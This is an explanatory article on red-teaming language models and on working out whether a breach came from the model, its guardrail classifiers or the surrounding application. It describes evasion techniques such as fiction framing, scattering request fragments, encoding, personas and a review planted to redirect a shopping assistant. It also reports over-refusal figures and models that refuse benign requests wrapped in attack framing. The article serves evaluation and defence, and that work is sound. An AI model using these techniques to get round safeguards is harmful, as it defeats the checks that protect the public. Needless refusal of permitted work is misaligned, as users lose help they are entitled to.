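# Jailbreak testing of language models and the attribution of failures to the model, the guardrails or the application

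## The model, its guardrails and the application around them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer such models to the public do not want them to write everything they can, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or working malicious code. A behavioural constraint is a rule about what a system must not do or say, stated precisely enough to test. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to break a behavioural constraint it normally follows. Red-teamers search for jailbreaks, usually on behalf of the company concerned, so that the company can address them before malicious users find them.

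Tracing a jailbreak to its source takes some investigation, because members of the public rarely use a model on its own. The model consists of the trained weights and the behaviour that training has put into them. Guardrails are separate components, usually classifiers, that screen what goes into the model or comes out of it and can block it. Everything else is the deployment wrapper, which includes standing instructions, the code that passes messages along, tools and their permissions, and the rules on who may use what. These parts often have different owners. A developer trains the model, a host runs it on its servers and sells access, and a business builds a product on top, though one company can play all these roles. Attribution is the finding that a breach came from the model, a guardrail, the wrapper or several of them together. It matters because the owner of one part often cannot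 repair another.

### A forbidden request on its way through

A hypothetical chain of hardware shops runs an assistant on its website, using a model rented through a cloud host. A visitor asks the assistant how to make a poisonous gas from products in the cleaning aisle.

Before the question reaches any model, an access check can turn the visitor away or assign a level of access based on account details, location or proof of profession. It does not examine the question. The chain controls this check for its own customers, while the developer and the host decide what access the chain has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry body's members, all large developers, gives the example of verified medical researchers who receive a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Different levels of access can use the same weights.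 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards.

The chain's software then places the question after a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the visitor does not normally see. The prompt might describe the shop, set a friendly tone and forbid advice on dangerous mixtures. The chain writes it, sometimes adding to text from the developer or host. A system prompt works only as far as the model follows it, because it cannot inspect or block anything itself. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act and classes such safety instructions as changes to the input, separate from the guards that screen and block.

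Next, an input classifier receives the visitor's message, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and can stop the request or send it to a different model. The developer or the host usually runs it, and a business can add its own. Blocking a request at this point avoids generating an answer, but the classifier has to classify the request without the model's answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that a guard passes as safe but correctly flags once it also has the model's response.

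If the classifier lets the question through, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents the application has fetched. The model can comply, decline or give part of an answer. A refusal is text that the model generates by the same process that would otherwise have generated the recipe. The developer controls this behaviour through training. The chain has only limited influence over it through the system prompt, unless the host also allows fine-tuning (further training on the chain's own examples).

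An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can stop the answer partway. The developer or host again controls the classifier, or the chain does if it has installed its own.

Many assistants can also take actions, such as searching the shop's files, placing an order or sending an email. Tool permissions govern those actions. The permission system receives each proposed action with the user's level of access, and can refuse it, hold it for a person's approval or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to sensitive systems. The chain sets most of these permissions because the tools belong to it. The model calls tools while it is still working, and their results are added to the text it works from, so one request may go through the permission system several times before the visitor gets a reply.

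Log review comes last. It happens too late to stop the answer, but it can cover many conversations at once and so reveal a forbidden task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. Reviewers can suspend an account or pass the case to whoever maintains the classifiers. Each party may keep its own records. The Frontier Model Forum describes how authorised Microsoft employees assess flagged content on Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts models. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable class of models to be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms.

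### How developers train a refusal

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a model has broad knowledge but no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of the behaviour they want, including forbidden requests followed by refusals, and adjust the weights until the model imitates them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question. Developers turn these preferences into a reward signal, and training shifts the model towards answers that earn a high reward. In a newer variant, an AI system makes the comparisons using written principles. Most developers combine these methods.

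Refusal training teaches a narrower habit than it appears to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) attributes this weakness to treating each prompt as either safe or unsafe, which makes the outcome depend on the intent the prompt displays, and a user can hide their intent. The paper proposes training on the safety of the answer instead, so that the model can still help with the harmless part of a request. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that refusals use much the same few words whatever the request. It hypothesizes that a model learns refusal as a special case rather than a general ability. If so, training on a stock refusal should resemble training on any other fixed sentence.

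The wording of training examples also has side effects. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals in the training data into a boilerplate statement and a rationale that explains it. Models trained on the boilerplate learned to rely on superficial cues, so they could refuse a question about where to shoot a good photo as if it were about shooting a person. Training on rationales alone reduced such false positives (harmless requests that a system refuses or blocks) at a comparable level of safety. No post-training method is yet clearly best. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three models of eight to nine billion parameters, small by commercial standards. None of the methods achieved all three of the study's goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour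 that small edits can correct.

Refusal training changes how the model replies to certain requests without removing its knowledge of chemistry. It does not target the facts behind a forbidden reply, and the model needs many of the same facts to explain why a label warns against mixing two cleaners. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as a change to surface behaviour that leaves the underlying capability in place. Its evidence includes research in which a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to undo a model's refusals. Those are far too few to teach a subject from scratch, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Jailbreaks also suggest this, because a prompt that contains no chemistry can elicit correct chemistry.

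Developers can in principle remove dangerous knowledge from a model, either by filtering it out of the training data or by trying to make the finished model unlearn it. Filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and security engineers need, and the model may still work out the missing material from what remains. Unlearning may suppress the knowledge without removing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) checks for this by running WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, after unlearning and again after further training. If the score recovers, the knowledge had only been suppressed.

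### What a classifier does differently

A classifier scores a piece of text, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. The classifier does not have to be helpful or write anything for the user. Its operator can move the threshold or retrain it without touching the model, whereas changing a trained refusal requires new training and may disturb the model's other behaviour. The classifier has a different role from the model but may have the same weights, since a second copy of the model can serve as a classifier when instructed to judge text instead of answering it.

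Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, give the condition for a successful jailbreak in a system that has one. Write R for the model's response and G for the harmful goal. If the guardrail inspects the response, the attack succeeds only when

Assess(R) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True,

where Assess is the guardrail's verdict and JUDGE is a test of whether the response fulfils the goal. For a guardrail that inspects the prompt, the prompt takes the place of R in the first term. The attacker therefore has to get past two mechanisms with different weaknesses. The formula also means that a harmful answer on the screen tells an investigator only that both let it pass, and not which of them was supposed to stop it.

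How much a classifier can catch depends heavily on the text it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced an input classifier and an output classifier, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could evade both. Some scattered fragments of a request through a long, harmless text, while others had the model reply in substitute terms that looked harmless without the question. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. The second rate is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities.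 The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers did not expect this to affect the comparison much.

A classifier can also work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it writes. The simplest version is a linear probe, which is unrelated to the tester's "probe", a single test input or conversation built to try a constraint. A linear probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations, but only a party with access to the model's internals can install it. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier of this type monitored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger, external classifier. The system then used a weighted sum of the two scores to decide. In a month's trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been genuine attacks,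 so false positives made up at most 0.05% of queries.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and prompt leaks

In a jailbreak, the user tries to persuade the model, whereas in a prompt injection someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a product review. Suppose a customer asks the hardware chain's assistant to sum up the reviews of a drill, and one review contains an order to send the customer's address to a stranger. The customer is not the attacker, but the model receives the request and the review as text in the same context and may act on both. Much of the fix then belongs in the wrapper, which determines what outside material reaches the model and what the assistant may do after reading it.

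Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, equated jailbreaking with direct prompt injection in *LLM01*, from an early version of its list of risks. Its later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques that can assist each other. According to the OECD, the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute, lists direct and indirect injection separately from misuse violations. The narrower usage works better for attribution because it preserves who supplied the hostile text and how it reached the model, which an investigator needs to know.

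A prompt leak, the disclosure of the system prompt, is usually less serious than it sounds. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises businesses not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and notes that attackers can work out most of its rules by watching how the application behaves. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains the daily transaction limit. If a customer who learns the limit can then exceed it, the bank's mistake was to leave enforcement to the model instead of to the software that moves the money. Putting a password in the system prompt is a similar mistake, and better refusals would not fix it. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), renames the entry "hidden context exposure" and widens it to any hidden context that an attacker can read back, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports.

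### One answer, three causes

This time, the visitor in the cleaning aisle says his question is research for a novel, and the assistant replies with a usable recipe. The transcript is short and fits at least three explanations.

The model may have failed. In that case, the developer had trained it to refuse such recipes, and the chain relied on that training and had no classifier for household chemicals. The model complied anyway because the request was framed as fiction. The developer has to train the model against this kind of disguise, and until then the chain can at most add a classifier.

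Perhaps, though, the chain had deliberately picked a model that discusses chemical hazards freely, because employees who clean up spills need the answers, and relied on an output classifier to keep those answers from the public. The classifier's training examples contained no fiction, and it scored the recipe as harmless, so it needs new examples that include fiction. Training the model to refuse would also stop the recipe, but the employees would lose a tool that was working as intended.

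Another possibility is that the classifier was good enough but never ran, because the chain switches it off for employees and a bug in the login code gave every visitor employee status. The chain's own programmers have to fix that bug. Since the visitor's screen looks the same in all these cases, investigators replay the conversation with parts of the system removed or replaced before deciding who was at fault.

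## Defining the constraint and what counts as breaking it

The recipe using cleaning products counts as a breach only if a rule already prohibited it, in words precise enough for two people to reach the same verdict. Company policies are seldom that precise. They list the purposes prohibited to customers, but a tester must decide whether the contents of a transcript broke a rule.

### From a policy sentence to a constraint

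The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins by rewording usage policies as requirements for safeguards. For example, a policy might state that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. The document also recommends naming the threat actors the developer has in mind and any assumptions behind the requirement. The rewording makes the constraint testable with prompts, because it now applies to the system instead of its customers. One successful prompt can show that the safeguards don't meet the requirement.

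The hardware chain's system prompt forbids advice on dangerous mixtures, but the scope of that ban is unclear. The constraint cannot simply ban naming the ingredients, because a warning never to combine two cleaners has to name them. To let a tester distinguish a breach from a safety warning, the constraint could be that the assistant must not give a visitor without a staff account quantities or steps for making a toxic gas from goods on sale, in any language or format, including fiction, but may name combinations to avoid. The chain would also state its assumptions, for instance that the visitor has no training in chemistry and can start a new conversation as often as he likes.

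The institute's next step is a plan that lists the safeguards. System safeguards stop a user who has access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep certain users out, and maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time. The developer then gathers evidence, preferably with outside help, schedules regular reassessments and decides whether all this is sufficient. The plan matters most for attribution because it shows an investigator which part was meant to stop a given request.

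Each probe should target one risk so that testers can measure and attribute the results, as *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications, recommends. It gives the example of a question about how to beat someone, which could concern a competition or an assault. A helpful answer to that question is weak evidence that the constraint was broken.

### Anthropic's four classes and the safety margin

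Sorting requests into just allowed and forbidden works badly in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests into four classes for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
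| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying past vulnerabilities | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests from the two lower classes as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but produces more false positives. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

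Suppose the classifier blocks a request to list the public services on a server, and the model complies after a tester rewords it. The classifier has missed a request that its operator wanted blocked, but the answer falls within the margin, which covers content that Anthropic does not consider highly concerning. This shows only that the classifier's outer boundary is imprecise. If the same rewording had produced prohibited content such as working ransomware, the constraint would have failed, because the margin exists to prevent such output.

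Pooling the two findings also distorts the success rate. An operator who widens the margin gives testers more blocked requests to get past, even if no more dangerous content gets out. An entry into the margin still deserves a follow-up, because the same technique may work on prohibited requests.

A classifier cannot verify who is making a high-risk dual-use request, and a penetration tester with a signed contract may type the same words as an intruder. Anthropic intends to block this class of requests on Fable 5 for now, so a probe that extracts an exploit is a breach whatever the tester's credentials. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only while other widely available models cannot find it, so a competitor's new release can move a request into the low-risk class. The constraint therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison.

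### What to record before the first probe

A result applies to the system under test, which is the exact combination of model, guardrails and wrapper that received the probe. Before starting, testers should record the model version, the endpoint (the service and address through which they reach the model), the full system prompt, which guardrails are on and at what settings, the tools available with their permissions, and the sampling settings. They should also record the date, since Anthropic notes that its classifiers may change in response to feedback. Testers measure the whole system when guardrails are on but only the model and its wrapper when they are off, so neither result can be substituted for the other.

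A product name is not enough to identify a model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. One of their attacks used a Qwen model to generate its prompts. The same model was also one of the eight, listed under its host's name for a compressed version, and the team noticed the overlap only after collecting the answers. Next time, the team will compare checkpoints (specific sets of saved weights) instead of names. The panel originally had ten models but lost two when the host changed its offering.

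Sampling settings matter because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. When Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, one model's refusal rate on plain harmful requests changed by 2 percentage points and another's by 5. Testers should also record the number of attempts per request, because a system that reliably refuses the first attempt can still comply later in a long series. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian institute, used an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request.

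### Requests without an attack, and harmless requests

Testers need to send the same harmful requests without any attack, to check that the system normally refuses them. If the assistant also hands over the recipe when a visitor asks for it outright, the story about a novel had little to do with the breach, and training the model against fictional framing would not fix it. Bin Safi used only requests that had drawn an explicit refusal when sent plainly at temperature 0, which makes each breach easier to interpret. Maple and colleagues sent every request with and without the attack and calculated the difference between the two rates of unsafe answers, which also shows how often the system fails without an attack.

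The other control set consists of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Without it, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 500 public adversarial prompts on threats to national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless prompt. For instance, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean adaptation, describes the harmless prompt as having similar keywords or topics but clearly innocent intent. This similarity makes the test informative because a guardrail that reacts to vocabulary will block both prompts.

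A model can have a low risk score but refuse many harmless prompts. On Scale AI's leaderboard for *Fortress*, which also includes private prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 12.96 out of 100 but refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.49% of them but had a risk score of 74.39. Claude 4 Opus in its reasoning mode scored 24.76 and refused 1.89%. Developers have since replaced these models, but the Claude 4 Opus result shows that a model can have a fairly low risk score without refusing a fifth of harmless prompts.

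Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train systems to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse even when the request inside is benign. Both control sets can miss this behaviour, because neither the plain harmful requests nor the matched harmless ones have that form. To detect it, a tester has to put harmless requests into the same attack framing and count the refusals.

### Grading the answer

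In early studies, researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. Filters for toxic language do not solve the problem, since a dangerous answer can be polite. Researchers increasingly have a language model compare the answer with the original request.

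A binary grader returns only breach or no breach. HarmBench uses a model fine-tuned for the purpose, and JailbreakBench uses a general model that follows fixed instructions. Other methods produce a score. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero, rates any other answer for how specific and how convincing it is, and combines the ratings into a number between 0 and 1. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences relevant to each, scores them on five levels and combines the scores by weight. For FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about each harmful prompt, and the score is the percentage of questions that at least two of the three model graders answer with yes. Some researchers also weight successes by severity.

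Testers need a cut-off to turn scores into an attack success rate (ASR), the share of probes that end in a breach. JADES uses cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 to separate failed, partially successful and successful attacks. For binary verdicts it uses 0.25, so partial successes count as breaches. A tester who used 0.75 instead could report a lower ASR for the same answers.

Partial compliance is hard to grade because an answer can sound like a refusal and still comply. Maple and colleagues grade tone and substance separately, each from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and Enablement measures whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry out the act. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a breach. If the hardware chain's assistant condemned poisoning and then listed working steps, the answer would score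 0 for Legitimization and 2 for Enablement. That would be a breach, although a grader that checked only for an opening refusal would pass it.

The reverse problem is an answer that complies eagerly but invents the chemistry. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated willingness to comply on a five-level scale and counted level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful, whether or not the instructions worked. Under the MLCommons rules, such an answer could score 2 for Legitimization by treating the request as routine, even if it enabled nothing. StrongREJECT would mark it down for vagueness, but a confident, detailed answer could still score well because the ratings do not directly measure accuracy, which only someone who knows the subject can check. This matters for attribution. A model that tries to help and gets the chemistry wrong has failed to refuse, but an output classifier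 whose only job is to stop usable recipes has not necessarily failed.

### Measuring the grader's own error

Graders can count a harmless answer as a breach (a false alarm) or pass over a real one (a miss). Researchers estimate how often each happens by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. Mu ran six grading methods on two such samples. Five of the methods needed a model as grader, and Mu used the same general model for all five, one without safety restrictions so that it wouldn't refuse to grade. JADES did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in one sample and 95.2% in the other. JailbreakBench agreed on 85.5% in the second sample, but a grader that never reported a breach would have agreed on 78%, because people had labeled only 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. Of the answers that JailbreakBench flagged, people considered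 64.7% to be breaches.

Researchers often correct for agreement by chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall proportions but assigned labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Bin Safi's experiment shows that graders can agree on most answers and still differ widely on how many count as compliance. Eight language models graded the same 900 answers from one model, using four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. They labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the answers as compliance. On 900 answers from a second model, the grader Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, while the reference grader, a larger commercial model, labelled 128. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers because most were obvious refusals. Their label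 counts imply a chance agreement of about 60%, which gives a kappa of 0.45.

The graders had labelled most of the missing cases as evasions. Their instructions described evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play or general overviews without harmful detail, and several of the attacks had framed their requests in those styles. Small graders appear to have reacted to the style, so the same framing that got past the model's refusals also hid the breach from the grader. Bin Safi recommends publishing the count for every label, since 180 evasions and no cases of compliance would alert a reader to the problem. Only general-purpose graders of seven to nine billion parameters mislabelled compliance in this way, and Bin Safi tested them only with instructions to answer in a single word.

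*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports errors in the opposite direction. It uses 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack, and finds that established graders did little better than chance. Some attacks owed much of their apparent success to false alarms. An attack that tries thousands of variations and stops at the first answer the grader flags will eventually find a grader error, whether or not it finds a breach. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real breaches. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after this correction.

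These results do not mean that graders do no better than chance on ordinary test data. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only answers that one automated grader had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. They judged 1,437 of these answers harmful, about 22% by the study's counts, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack in this study, whereas it agreed with people 88.3% of the time in Mu's first sample. The selection of answers probably explains much of this difference, but it may not explain all of it, since Mu's second sample also excluded refusals and graders still performed fairly well on it.

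Other recent checks are more favourable. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), a model grader agreed with the majority of three experts on the safety of 90 of 100 answers, while the experts agreed with one another 82% of the time on average. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.741 between model and human graders on final answers, from a balanced sample of 80. These samples are small, and reliability depends on the material being graded. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model graders were better at recognising violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, two recently published graders gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two models.

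Graders err in either direction, so testers cannot reuse a correction factor from another study. They need human labels on a sample of the answers from their own tests, including some that the grader passed as harmless. MLCommons advises checking the error separately for each family of attacks, because an overall figure can hide a systematic error in one family. More than one person should label at least part of the sample. When Bin Safi had volunteers grade some of the 1,800 answers, they confirmed the reference grader's label of evasion less than half the time and found more compliance overall than the grader had.

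### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues combined these elements in a single test, with 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, or 264 in all. They sent each request to eight openly available models, both plainly and rewritten with known single-message attacks. An automated grader classified the answers. Its summary measure is the Resilience Gap,

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack,

where NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of answers that break no rule. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, so the gap is 7.57 percentage points. Quoting 18.65% alone would blame the attacks for failures that also occur without them.

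The average hides large differences between categories. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest increase, while those in the sexual content category fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Some baselines rest on very few answers: 1.56% is three of the 192 answers that eight models gave to 24 requests. The requests were also not a random sample. The team picked ones that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a preliminary test, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. The baseline therefore does not measure how often these models fail on harmful requests in general.

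Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have refused because they recognised the form of the attack. They may also have given harmless answers because they didn't understand requests that the attack had encoded or rearranged. Bin Safi saw signs of this in a small Qwen model, where the reference grader classed 99 of 100 answers to encoded requests as neither refusal nor compliance, and the other as a refusal. Larger models are usually better at decoding, so this explanation is less convincing for these three.

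Another possibility is that the models complied in a form the grader could not read. Chance may also have contributed, since a model with an average baseline gave only about 29 unsafe answers to 264 plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. Having people read the answers would expose grader errors and misunderstood requests. Testing harmless requests in the same attack framing would show whether the models were refusing because of the framing itself.

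The grader's error also limits what the headline figures can support. On a separate set of 859 human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of breaches and raised a false alarm on 37.9% of harmless answers. Nine reviewers had agreed well on whether the first 40 answers were breaches (0.88 on the study's measure), but a single reviewer labelled the rest. If v is the true share of unsafe answers, these error rates would produce a measured share of

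0.836v + 0.379(1 − v),

which cannot fall below 37.9% even if every answer is harmless. The benchmark's actual figures are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the error rates cannot hold for its answers as a whole. The human-labelled set may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easier to grade. Without an error rate for the benchmark's own answers, nobody can properly correct the 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues consider the grader stable enough to rank systems against a common reference, but caution that its errors may vary with the system and the attack.

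Version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The fall to 7.57 in version 1.0 does not show that models became safer, because MLCommons had changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the grader. Version 0.7 set out a method and published no scores. The choice of attacks alone can change the average substantially. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other kinds of attack did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The choice of models matters at least as much. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure, so the five larger ones must have averaged near zero.

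## Building and sampling the probes

The choice of attacks can change a success rate substantially, so testers need a stated rule for choosing them. A probe combines a harmful request with a technique for getting it past the safeguards, and there are too many combinations to try them all. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) catalogue the techniques and test a sample of the combinations. Their study for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four leading systems in July 2026.

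### Sixty-seven building blocks

The catalogue has 67 building blocks, each with one of four roles.

| Role | Number | What it does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request inside another task, such as a story or an unfinished document | Whether the system recognises the request in that setting |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context, such as a persona or a claim of authority, without carrying the request | Whether the context weakens a refusal |
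| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image | Whether training and screening cover that form |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the first answer | Whether the system keeps to the constraint when a user persists |

A variant is a fully specified combination of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and sometimes a follow-up. Transforms are limited to one because models often cannot read text that has gone through several. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, which alone allows about two million combinations (2²¹). After the team ruled out invalid combinations, more than 100 million variants remained.

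The team took most of the mechanisms from published research, public code and online forums, but usually wrote its own versions. Developers patch attacks that circulate widely, so a test that copied public prompts word for word might only show that a developer had seen them. Finished prompt sets have a similar problem if they leak into training data. FORTRESS has more than 1,010 expert-written prompts, and Knight and colleagues keep some of them private for that reason.

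Building blocks can act on different parts of the input, including the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, the current message and tool results. Someone who uses a model through its API, the interface for programmers, can often control several of these, while a visitor to the hardware chain's website can only type messages. A breach that requires rewriting the system prompt is therefore a finding about the API, and testers would have to show separately that it affects the website.

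### From 1,500 variants to a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, half the requests are for specialised technical details with no mention of a harmful purpose, and the other half have a plainly harmful purpose. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in one or more domains. To qualify, a variant that works on all 36 requests of one type must still work on at least 18 of the other.

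The variants came from two pools, each spread evenly across the core strategies. For the random pool, software assembled 1,000 variants and chose the other building blocks at random. For the expert pool, one experienced red-teamer specified 500 variants, including what to combine with the core strategies.

Sending every variant with every request to four systems would have taken 2.16 million probes. The team instead screened the variants in stages, separately for each system and domain:

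1. Each variant faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. Those that passed faced 24 new requests from the same domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 requests and had to reach the 75% threshold.

The opening stage needed only 240,000 probes. Although this screen is small, it should rarely discard a good variant by chance. If the eight requests are a random sample from a domain, a variant that works on exactly three quarters of that domain's requests has about a 3% chance of failing the screen.

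The team tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through their developers' APIs, with whatever guardrails each developer had installed. The results therefore describe each model together with its guardrails. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's API blocked all of them before the model generated anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked most requests in biology and cyber but few in the other domains, and Gemini's API blocked few outside biology.

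The plain requests also served as a control. The team sent each one ten times and counted it as a success if any answer complied. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Fable 5 with none. Most later successes must therefore have depended on the jailbreaks.

Test conditions differed slightly between systems. The team tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three and capped its answers at a shorter length. In the opening stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two systems that did best, at a disadvantage.

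### Random search and expert guidance

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most of those from the random pool worked in only one.

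Both searches nevertheless found much the same weak points. Timm and colleagues calculated each pool's average success rate for Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains, which gave ten pairs of figures. The rank correlation between the pools was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the ten cases ranked in the same order in both. They conclude that the expert exploited known weaknesses more effectively but did not find different ones.

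This conclusion holds only within the catalogue, because the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the random search. The correlation also covers only which domains were weak, so it does not show that the same techniques succeeded in both pools. Another red-teamer might have chosen differently. Still, random search appears to be a low-effort way to find weak domains, and an expert can then show how reliably an attacker could exploit them.

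The two columns add up to 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) calls the 448 "distinct". They are distinct variants, but many may share most of their building blocks, so the total is not a count of separate weaknesses.

### What zero successes can rule out

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random variants does not show that none exist. If a share p of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance that n independent draws would miss every one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

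(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

Up to about 0.3% of variants could therefore be universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 in a space of 100 million. Statisticians often estimate this upper limit with the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three.

The bound is much looser for any single technique. Each core strategy received about 43 of the random draws, and the same calculation with n = 43 gives nearly 7%. A system could therefore be seriously vulnerable to one strategy without this sample revealing it. The 500 expert variants do not tighten either bound, because a person chose them and the formula requires random draws. They still provide other evidence, because they often worked on two systems but failed to produce a universal jailbreak on the other two.

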